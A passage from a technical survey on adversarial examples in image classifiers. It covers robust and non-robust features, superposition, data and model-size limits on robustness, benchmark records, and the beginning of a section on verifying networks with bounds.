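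In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that the perturbations are not needed. He trained a ResNet-18 for two epochs, to 63.1% test accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered images reached 49.7% test accuracy. Wallace attributes this to distillation, in which the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that features pass between the networks this way, and said this was their own hypothesis. If the first network links green backgrounds with frogs, the second can learn that link from the first's mistakes, and the link helps on new images only because it is a real pattern in the data.

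The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who constructed adversarial examples that carry no useful feature. Besides the target network f, he trained ten more networks f_i on the same data. His attack minimises

L(f, x, target) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y)

so it looks for images that fool f while the other ten still classify them correctly. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 it fooled f 98.6% of the time, about as often as PGD. But only 0.8% of its examples also fooled a freshly trained network into the same wrong class, against 52.1% for PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with these images, the new network got 2.5% of the test images right and gave the shifted answer on 75.9%.

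Nakkiran also made a task with no fragile patterns to learn, in which a network must tell all-black images from all-white ones. A simple classifier can withstand perturbations of 0.9 on this task. A ResNet-18 trained with 10% of the labels wrong was still robust after one epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels. Once it had fitted 99.9% of its training data, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost all test images.

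Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claimed only that many do, so fixing flaws in training would not remove them. They added that Nakkiran's examples strengthen their case in one respect, because a new network also learns nothing from perturbations that do not transfer between networks. Both points are fair. Their further argument, that networks rely more on the non-robust features in the next-class dataset, is weaker. It rests on the 43.7% against 16.2%, but in Nakkiran's own run with ordinary PGD at 8/255, correct answers made up 23.7% and shifted ones 40.4%. Which features networks rely on more seems to depend on the attack and its radius.

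### How training might remove fragile components

These experiments do not explain why gradient descent picks up fragile patterns, or how adversarial training gets rid of them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proved an answer for a two-layer ReLU network on data of the form

x = Mz + noise, y = sign(w*·z)

The columns of M are d mutually perpendicular patterns, and z gives the amount of each in the image. Only about k of the d amounts are nonzero, and those have magnitude at least 1/√k. The vector w* gives every pattern a similar influence on the label.

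In ordinary training, each gradient step moves a neuron's weights in a direction that correlates with the label on average. Many neurons come to respond strongly to a single pattern, but their weights also accumulate small amounts of nearly all the others, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. This mixture has little effect on a clean image, which contains few of the patterns. But a perturbation that contains a little of every pattern acts on every part of the mixture at once.

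The ordinarily trained network therefore has almost perfect clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited training data, so overfitting cannot be the cause of its vulnerability. Adversarial training with a one-step gradient attack removes most of the mixture, and the network then withstands every perturbation of the same radius, not just those the attack finds. Allen-Zhu and Li call this feature purification. In their account, adversarial training cleans a small part of each feature rather than learning new robust features or discarding whole non-robust ones.

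The proof depends on the simplifying assumptions that the output weights are fixed, the ReLU thresholds follow a preset schedule, and adversarial training starts from a network that has already had ordinary training. Allen-Zhu and Li also report purification in AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, where most neurons' weights kept nearly the same direction during adversarial training. Starting from trained weights probably contributes to that similarity.

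In the lazy regime, a network's weights move so little during training that its features stay as they were at random initialisation. Training changes only how the network combines those features, and a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel describes the outcome. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, on the same data, no training algorithm can give this kernel model meaningful robust accuracy at the radius their adversarially trained network withstands. The same holds for linear classifiers and low-degree polynomials.

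A robust classifier has to ignore weak signals while responding to strong ones. A linear classifier adds up all d signals, so a perturbation of ℓ2 length around 1/√d can reverse its decision. A classifier that ignores every signal below 1/(2√k) withstands perturbations that are small compared with 1/√k. For d = 10,000 and k = 28, 1/√d is 0.01 and 1/√k is about 0.19. The proof covers only one kernel and one kind of data, but *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) cites Wang and colleagues (2022), who also found the lazy regime insufficient to explain robustness. On this evidence, adversarial training has to change the features.

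Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, used data closer to Ilyas and colleagues' distinction between robust and non-robust features. In their data, each image consists of patches, and each class has one robust and one non-robust feature. A few patches contain the robust feature (like a cat's ears) at high strength α. Many more contain the non-robust feature (like faint texture) at low strength β. The attack radius is of the same order as β, and all features are perpendicular to each other.

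The network that Li and Li analyze has two layers and a smoothed ReLU that is cubic near zero, so a feature's early growth depends on the sum of the cubes of its strengths across patches. Suppose the robust feature appears in one patch with strength 5, and the non-robust feature appears in 1,000 patches with strength 1. The sums are 125 and 1,000, so ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust feature. If an attack lowers the strength in every patch by 1, the sums become 64 and 0, which favors the robust feature. Li and Li proved that adversarial training with a one-step attack strengthens the learning of robust features and suppresses that of non-robust ones. Their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, match this result.

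In this model, adversarial training shifts the network from one set of features to another, whereas in Allen-Zhu and Li's model it cleans the features the network already has. Much of the difference comes from the data, because the sparse patterns in Allen-Zhu and Li's model do not include a separate non-robust set that training could drop.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained a small network to compress 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, into 20 dimensions, where they have to overlap, and then reconstruct them. Adversarial training made the network completely drop the 70 weak features, and only those, at all four sparsity levels tested, including two at which ordinary training dropped none. The setting favours this outcome because the attack radius was several times the largest value a weak feature could take, and the task was reconstruction rather than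 classification.

### What features add to the geometric account

The feature account explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If two networks have learned the same fragile patterns from the same kind of data, one perturbation can fool both. A steep loss explains why a small perturbation is enough to fool one network, but not why it would also fool another, since the losses of two separately trained networks could be steep in unrelated directions. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, adversarial examples provably transfer because the harmful perturbation depends on the data and not on the particular network.

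The distinction between robust and non-robust features also helps to explain why the saliency maps of adversarially trained networks follow the shapes in the picture. When Tsipras and colleagues attacked such networks with a much larger radius than in training, the altered images often looked like real members of another class, after both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training. The gradient penalty that Lunk and colleagues studied predicts sparse gradients for ℓ∞ training, but not that following the gradient will turn one recognisable object into another.

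The two accounts are compatible, and a model that Ilyas and colleagues solved exactly, up to a small approximation, shows how. Two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, which describes the spread in each direction. The best ordinary classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ. Training against ℓ2 attacks replaces Σ with

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and λ generally falls as the radius grows. Suppose μ = (1, 0.1) and the variances are 1 and 0.01. The ordinary weights are (1, 10), so the classifier relies mostly on the second direction, where the class means are close together but the data hardly vary. With λ = 2, the robust weights are about (0.54, 0.17).

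The shift in weights has three effects. The distance from a class mean to the boundary grows from 0.20 to 0.98. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line joining the means also rises from 0.20 to 0.98, so the gradient now points towards the other class. Clean accuracy falls from 92% to 85% because the classifier stops using a useful but fragile direction.

In deep networks it is harder to tell whether flattening the loss reduces reliance on fragile features or reducing that reliance flattens the loss. The gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues produced most of the robustness of adversarial training without perturbed images, but penalizing steep responses would also discourage fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues obtained robustness by changing only the training images, which may have flattened the loss too. Only the geometric account explains Nakkiran's result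 with black and white images. Those images contain no fragile pattern to unlearn, and the network became vulnerable because fitting the wrong labels required its output to change steeply between nearby images.

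## Interference between features that share neurons

In the feature account, networks are fragile because some useful patterns in the data are faint enough for a small perturbation to reverse. Another account attributes part of the fragility to how a network stores its features. If two features share neurons, changing one also changes the value the network computes for the other, and an attacker can combine many of these side effects.

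### How overlap helps an attacker

Suppose that a layer represents each feature by a direction in the space of its neurons' activations. If feature i has the value a_i and the direction v_i, with length 1, the activations are

h = Σ_i a_i v_i

and the next layer can read feature j by projecting them onto v_j:

v_j·h = a_j + Σ over i ≠ j of a_i (v_i·v_j)

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It is zero when all the feature directions are perpendicular, but a layer with m neurons can have at most m perpendicular directions. In superposition, the layer represents more than m features, so some of their directions must overlap.

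*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks learn to share neurons between features when the features are sparse (zero on most inputs). One network had to store five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, it stored only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Sparse features rarely occur together, so interference is usually small, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove it.

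An attacker can activate features in combinations that ordinary data almost never contain. If a target feature overlaps each of 100 others by 0.1, its readout has weights (1, 0.1, 0.1, …). When three of the others are active at strength 1, they add interference of 0.3, which a bias of −0.3 cancels. But an attacker who can change every feature by up to ε can shift the readout by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which is (1 + 100 × 0.1)ε = 11ε. Without overlap, the maximum shift would be ε. If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the whole change, overlap multiplies the maximum shift by the ℓ2 norm, √(1 + 100 × 0.01), or about 1.4.

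The formula is the same as for a linear classifier, with overlaps as the weights. Interference is therefore a possible cause of steep gradients and is compatible with the geometric account. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the square of the Euclidean factor averages at least n/m, so 100 features in 20 dimensions give a root-mean-square factor of at least 2.2. These figures apply if the attacker can adjust features directly. A real attacker changes pixels, and how far that moves each feature depends on the earlier layers.

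### Interventions in toy models

Elhage and colleagues' toy network takes a list of feature values x, compresses it with a matrix W and reconstructs it as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

"Toy Models of Superposition" studied small networks that represent more features than they have neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Vulnerability to adversarial attack more than tripled as superposition formed. The attacks had an ℓ2 length of up to 10% of the average input's. Gradient attacks struggled on very sparse data because the ReLUs were off 99% of the time, a case of gradient masking. The researchers instead calculated the attacks from the matrix WᵀW, where W is the network's weight matrix and each row of WᵀW holds one feature's overlaps with all the others. They hesitated to apply the result to real networks, since other theories already explain adversarial examples without superposition.

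In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used the same design, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, to test cause and effect. They measured superposition as features per dimension, which is the sum of the squared entries of W divided by the number of hidden units. Stored features have directions of length close to 1, so the sum is roughly the number of stored features.

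In the first intervention, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity, from every feature always present to each present 10% of the time. Sparser data produced more superposition and more vulnerability. When they repeated Elhage and colleagues' calculated attack, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. Sparsity also changes the test inputs, but they argue that this should make the networks less vulnerable, because fewer active features leave fewer ReLUs open to an attack. Vulnerability dipped when networks stored features in antipodal pairs (two features pointing in opposite directions), an exception to the trend that they could not explain.

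The second intervention was adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. It lowered the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. In one pair of networks compared in detail, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one. Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar reduction in a brief trial, but superposition disappeared completely only when the attacks reached 80% of the input's length.

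The adversarially trained networks often resisted attack better than their amount of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as the total amount. The test may also overstate these networks' robustness, because it used the same kind of one-step attack as their training.

### Attack directions and transfer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied which input values an attack changes. In their synthetic task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network compresses the evidence for k classes into m dimensions, then computes a score for each class. Knowing the rule that determines the correct class, the researchers could recompute that class after every perturbation and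 count an attack as successful only if it had stayed the same.

The ℓ2 perturbation that most raises the score of class t relative to class s is

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where W_e is the compression matrix and w_c is the direction that gives class c its score. The trained networks store evidence for a class along roughly the same direction, so the attack changes class i's inputs in proportion to w_i·(w_t − w_s). Suppose classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an attacker wants to turn 1 into 2. If class 3 points along (1, 1)/√2, the product is zero and its inputs stay unchanged. If it points along (1, −1)/√2, the product is −1.41, against −1 for class 1 and +1 for class 2. The attack then changes the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for either of the classes it is trying to swap.

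PGD perturbations matched the predicted direction closely, with cosines of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This match alone is weak evidence about superposition, because PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the score difference points in the predicted direction whether or not the feature directions overlap.

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starts on data with different correlations. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network transferred to another. Correlations between pairs of classes raised this to 33%, and a correlation pattern that placed all the classes in a fixed circular order raised it to 98%. The feature account attributes transfer to networks learning the same features, but networks may also need to arrange those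 features similarly before they share attacks.

Gorton and Lewis also apply interference to the next-class experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks trained on cat images with a "deer" perturbation learned to recognise real deer. They suggest that the perturbations contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. The worked example gives some support to this, since its best Euclidean perturbation is proportional to (1, 0.1, 0.1, …) and half of that perturbation's squared length lies in the target feature. A new network could learn from that half, although the other half would teach it false associations.

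To test removal, Stevinson and colleagues made the hidden layer as wide as the number of classes. The class directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.2:

| Hidden layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
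| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes seem to make the task harder even without superposition, since accuracy with one class per dimension is lower for five classes than for two. But the number of classes cannot explain most of the decline, because robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. The higher accuracy in five dimensions could come from less overlap or from the greater capacity of a wider layer, and this comparison cannot separate the two.

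### Why robust training might reduce superposition

Elimadi's compression experiment used the same toy network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features, 70 of them weak. The weak features, which were meant to be fragile, reached values of at most 0.2, while the strong ones reached up to 6.0. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features. This suggests that superposition falls because the network stops storing fragile features, so fewer features have to share the same space.

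Low amplitude makes a feature easy to overwrite, but it also makes the feature unimportant to the training loss. Because that loss is the squared reconstruction error, losing a strong feature raises it 30² = 900 times as much as losing a weak one. Low importance alone was not enough to make the network drop the weak features, since ordinary training kept all of them at the two highest sparsity levels. The experiment does not show whether adversarial training removed them because they were easy to overwrite or because losing them raised the loss least. In a classifier, easily overwritten features can matter to the loss, since many faint features together may predict the label better than one strong feature.

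Elimadi also ran the experiment with all features at the same amplitude, so none was built to be more fragile than the rest. Adversarial training again dropped more features than ordinary training at all four sparsity levels. The effect therefore does not require fragile features. The four levels, from 0.78 to 0.90, were chosen to show the effect. At 0.7 and below, both kinds of training dropped most features, and at 0.98 and above, both kept all of them.

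### Evidence from larger networks

Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder as an indirect measure of superposition in image classifiers, because nobody knows a classifier's true features and researchers therefore cannot count its features per dimension directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. They reasoned that more superposition would mean more features to rebuild and more confusion between them, which would increase the error.

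Gorton and Lewis applied an autoencoder to four ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, one trained normally and three trained against ℓ2 attacks of increasing size. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoder's error was lower for the more robust networks. They wrote that they could think of no change, other than a reduction in superposition, that would lower the error.

Robust networks' activations may vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct whether or not their features overlap. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found such a change in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Further training against perturbed word embeddings lowered the autoencoder's error by 2.65%, compared with the same amount of ordinary training. It also reduced the number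 of dictionary features active in a name-completion task by 26%. As the adversarial training grew stronger, the variance of the activations became more concentrated in a few directions. Elimadi takes this as independent confirmation that the representation became simpler, but it could also lower the error without any change in superposition.

Gorton and Lewis's second measurement has a similar weakness. In the last stage of the ResNet, clean images activated 126 dictionary features on average, FGSM images 128 and PGD images 351. An attack that exploits interference should activate many features, as PGD did. But PGD also produces activations unlike those the autoencoder learned to reconstruct, which could raise the count too.

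Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained a different answer with another measure based on autoencoders. They calculate each dictionary feature's share p_i of the total activation and define the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition, which correlated at 0.94 with reference values in toy models.

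Adversarial training does not lower F everywhere, as it should if superposition were the main cause of vulnerability. In small networks that had to distinguish only two classes, F rose up to twofold. With ten classes it fell by up to 60%, though it still rose in the widest single-layer networks. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones, but the rise disappeared when the network had a quarter of its normal width. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes some features when capacity is short.

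This could reconcile the two ResNet-18 studies, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave less spare capacity than CIFAR-10's ten. No experiment has tested that explanation, and the measures also differ. F reflects how evenly activation is spread over the dictionary, not how much the feature directions overlap, and it depends on the autoencoder's settings. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unknown whether deep networks in general need this mechanism to be vulnerable, or how common it is in them.

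The closest thing to a test that removes superposition from an image classifier suggests that superposition is not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, at least in the final layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the ten class scores. Widening this layer from 2 dimensions to 10 reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12. Attacks also followed the pattern of the overlaps less closely, with the correlation falling from 0.89 to 0.16. Yet accuracy under PGD at 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, while clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Of the images that each network classified correctly without an attack, about 20% were still classified correctly under attack with the narrow layer and 15% with the wide one.

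Stevinson and colleagues cite the flat robust accuracy as evidence that low capacity does not cause the networks' vulnerability. It also means that removing most of the overlap in the last layer did not make the networks robust. Features in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, may still have interfered. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

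## How data and model size limit robustness

A flatter loss, fewer fragile features and less overlap between features do not determine how far adversarial training can get. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), a wide network learned to resist PGD on nearly all its CIFAR-10 training images but kept only 47% robust accuracy on test images. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so most of its errors under attack were on images it classified correctly without the attack. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that the 50,000 training images were too few. Other researchers have asked whether the networks are also too small.

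### Why robust learning can need more data

Schmidt and colleagues proved that such a shortage can occur, using a simple distribution. Each example has d values and a label y of +1 or −1:

x = yθ + noise

Here θ is an unknown vector of length √d, and the noise in each coordinate is normal with standard deviation σ. A learner can average y·x over n examples to get an estimate w of θ, then classify new inputs by the sign of w·x. If σ is at most a small multiple of d^(1/4), a single example is enough for 99% clean accuracy.

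Suppose that d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 5. After training on one example, the classifier has an average margin of about 10,000 on new inputs, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it is almost always right. As in the earlier linear case, an ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. The entries of w are mostly noise, and their average size is 4.1 instead of the 1 it would be without noise. An attack with ε = 0.25 therefore lowers the margin by about 10,200, and accuracy drops to roughly 50%. The errors in w mostly cancel on clean inputs, but the attack makes them add up. With ten examples the errors are smaller, so the same attack lowers the margin by only about 3,800 and the classifier is still almost always right.

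When noise dominates, each entry of w has a size of about σ/√n, where n is the number of examples. If σ is proportional to d^(1/4), the attack lowers the margin by an amount on the order of ε·d^(5/4)/√n. To keep this reduction below the average margin of d, n must grow on the order of ε²√d.

No other learning algorithm, linear or not, can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is about the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer. In this model, the classifier w = θ is both accurate and robust, but the learner has too few examples to find it. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, accuracy and robustness conflict even with unlimited data.

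The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But rounding each value to +1 or −1 before classification erases any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is then enough. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, which may explain why networks reached about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST early on. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off at a smaller training set than robust accuracy did, as the first model predicts. Neither model gives the number of images that CIFAR-10 would need.

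### The law of robustness

In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a universal law of robustness, which concerns the number of parameters. It limits how small the Lipschitz constant can be, which is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the ℓ2 length of the input change that causes it. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, states the law in this form, up to logarithmic factors:

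Lip(f) ≥ C · Δ · √(nd/p)

The function f has p parameters and fits n examples with d values each, and C is a constant. Δ is the amount by which the training error falls below the noise level, which is the squared error that no function can avoid on new data because the labels are partly random. A function whose training error is below this level has memorised some of the randomness.

About n parameters are typically enough to fit n noisy points in d dimensions, but a model needs on the order of nd to fit them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded as n and d grow.

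The law assumes that the labels contain noise, that the parameters are bounded and that the output changes smoothly with them. It also assumes isoperimetry, which means that every bounded function with Lipschitz constant L satisfies

P(|f(x) − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

for some constant c. In high dimensions, a smooth function then takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Examples include the uniform distribution on a sphere and a normal distribution with variance 1/d in each direction.

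The law follows from isoperimetry by a counting argument. A fixed smooth function varies by only about L/√d over the data, so the chance that it matches the noise in n labels well enough is around exp(−ndΔ²/L²). A model with p parameters can produce roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, ignoring a logarithmic factor in the exponent. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least of order ndΔ²/L², and solving for L gives the law.

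For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The law's lower bound on steepness is about five times as high for a network with 6 million parameters as for one with 154 million. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, not exact thresholds, because Peter's version with explicit constants contains a factor of 1/512. Photographs probably vary along far fewer than 3,072 independent directions, which would lower the number of parameters needed. The Lipschitz constant measures the maximum steepness over the whole input space, so a network could be steep far from any photograph and still be flat around real images.

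The factor d depends heavily on isoperimetry. For arbitrary bounded data, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a bound that grows only like n^(1/d), which is 1.004 at CIFAR-10's size. Peter allows large deviations to be more common than under isoperimetry, though still exponentially rare. The original rate then holds as long as p times a logarithmic factor is at most about 61n. Beyond that, the bound weakens and requires only on the order of n√d parameters for a smooth fit, or about 2.8 million for CIFAR-10.

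### Smooth fitting and robustness on new data

The law concerns functions that fit their training data, and Bubeck and Sellke left open how it relates to robustness on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connected the two with a short argument. Let R be the clean squared loss on the training data and ρ the radius of an ℓ2 attack. Within that radius the output can move by at most Lρ, so the training loss under attack is at most (√R + Lρ)². On new data the loss cannot fall below the noise level σ². Therefore

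robust test loss − robust training loss ≥ σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.04, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16. A smaller L raises this lower bound, because it reduces the loss under attack on the training data but cannot remove the noise from new labels. A fit that has memorised label noise therefore has a higher robust loss on new data than on the training data, even if it is very smooth.

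Most of this gap is the ordinary effect of memorising noise, as the same formula gives 0.21 with no attack. The gap does not show that a smooth network is fragile on new images. More and colleagues also give no number of parameters that would make a network robust. Their lower bound on the Lipschitz constant still grows only like n^(1/d) when they consider all smooth functions together. For functions with a small robust loss, the bound also depends on the attack radius. The results are theoretical and use squared loss, whereas most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy.

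Memorising noise can be harmless when the noise is in the images and not in the labels. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on images made of patches. One patch contains a class signal of length ‖μ‖, and the others contain only noise. If the signal is strong enough for the number of training images, adversarial training drives the robust training loss almost to zero, and the robust test error is still at most

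exp(−C·d·SNR²·(1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, τ is the attack radius per patch and C is a constant. If C·d·SNR² is 10, the bound is 0.005% without an attack and 8% when τ is half the signal's length.

The attack radius also affects what the transformer learns. At small radii, training works much as it does on clean images. At moderate radii, the attention weights, which control how much each patch contributes, stay nearly uniform, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still overfit harmlessly, but it needs a stronger signal or more images to do so. At larger radii, the test error becomes substantial. The proof requires d to be larger than the square of the number of training images, which is far from true of CIFAR-10. Experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet still agreed with the predicted pattern.

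### Scaling laws and the predicted ceiling

None of these theorems predicts the robust accuracy of a particular network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated it from experiments instead. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, then fitted the adversarial loss with the formula

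L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. With good synthetic images, the formula implies that as the computing budget grows, N and D should increase at about the same rate.

Earlier record networks had been too large for their training data. A network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack with the same training compute that a network of 267 million parameters had used to reach 70.69%. The largest run used 500 million training samples, including 300 million distinct synthetic images. It reached 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 93.68% clean accuracy, a record at the time.

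By the nd rule, a network would need over 900 billion parameters to fit label noise smoothly in 300 million images, and this one had only a few hundred million. It could still be robust because the rule applies only to networks that fit noise, and this one probably didn't, since it saw most of its synthetic images just once or twice.

The success of synthetic images is also relevant to Schmidt and colleagues' explanation. A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 adds no information about the classes beyond what the original 50,000 images contain. If its images still improve robustness, earlier training had not reached the most robustness that the original images allow.

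According to the fitted formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether the remaining errors were really errors. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the record network got wrong. The people averaged about 64% correct. Assuming they classified all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

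The team judged 727 of the images invalid because fewer than two of the four raters gave the original label and no one gave it confidently. Some of these images no longer showed any clear object, and in 39% of them, most people chose the same wrong class as the network. With the invalid images removed, robust accuracy was 79.49% for the network and 96.46% for people. At 8/255, then, the perturbation ball can contain images that no longer fit the original label, and a classifier that kept the label for them would be ignoring what they show.

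The close match between the predicted ceiling and human accuracy may be partly a coincidence. Human accuracy was measured on only three people, all from the research team, and the attack targeted the network, not the people. The ceiling is also an extrapolation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, several hundred million times as many as their record run, and concluded that progress would need better algorithms and architectures.

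### Current records

In July 2026, Bunzel found that the newest entries on the RobustBench leaderboard dated from 2024. The top entry in each of its four categories used MeanSparse, a step that Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, added to networks that had already had adversarial training:

| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, before MeanSparse | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse |
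|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.60% | 73.71% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 84.97% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 42.67% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 59.56% | 62.12% |

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. The record robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 is 30 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, while the accuracy of the best ordinary networks differs by only about 3 points. This is consistent with robust learning needing more images per class, although similar classes may also be easier for an attacker to confuse.

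MeanSparse changes the inputs to a network's activation functions but not its weights. For each channel of each layer, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation s of these inputs over the whole training set. It then replaces every value within αs of the mean with μ and leaves the rest unchanged. Amini and colleagues searched for the α that gave the most robustness while keeping clean accuracy nearly the same. The derivative is zero within αs of the mean, as with thermometer encoding, so part of the gain in robustness could be gradient masking that AutoAttack misses.

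Scale brought a larger gain on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a very large vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a collection of over a billion web images. The network reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy, which was 11.4 points above the previous record, though it does not hold the leaderboard's record. To save computation, they used attacks of only two or three steps and kept most of the 5.12 billion training samples to a width of 84 pixels.

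Data and model size help explain how robust a network can become, but not which internal change makes it robust. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues on models that train only a final layer on top of fixed random features. In the setting they studied, these models stay fragile however large they are. MeanSparse, by contrast, raises robust accuracy without adding data or parameters. Amini and colleagues attribute the gain to blocking non-robust features that survive adversarial training in weakened form. If they are right, even the most robust networks on record still contain some of the small, fragile components that Allen-Zhu and Li's purification is supposed to remove.

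## Bounding a network's outputs over the whole ball

Every robust accuracy quoted so far was measured by attacking the network, and an attack can miss a perturbation that changes the network's prediction. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a handwritten eight that a network still classified as an eight after 200 steps of PGD with 10 random restarts at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search of the same ball found a perturbation that made the network classify the image as a two.

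To rule out such misses, a verifier computes a number B_i for each wrong class i such that

f_y(x′) − f_i(x′) ≥ B_i for every x′ in the ball

The smallest B_i is a lower bound on the margin, so the image is certified if every B_i is positive. The best possible B_i is the exact minimum of the score difference, but finding it is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Fast verifiers therefore compute a lower value. They are sound, meaning they never certify a false property, but not complete, meaning they fail to prove some true ones.

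A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how the main methods differ:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), margin = 3.5 − h1 − h2

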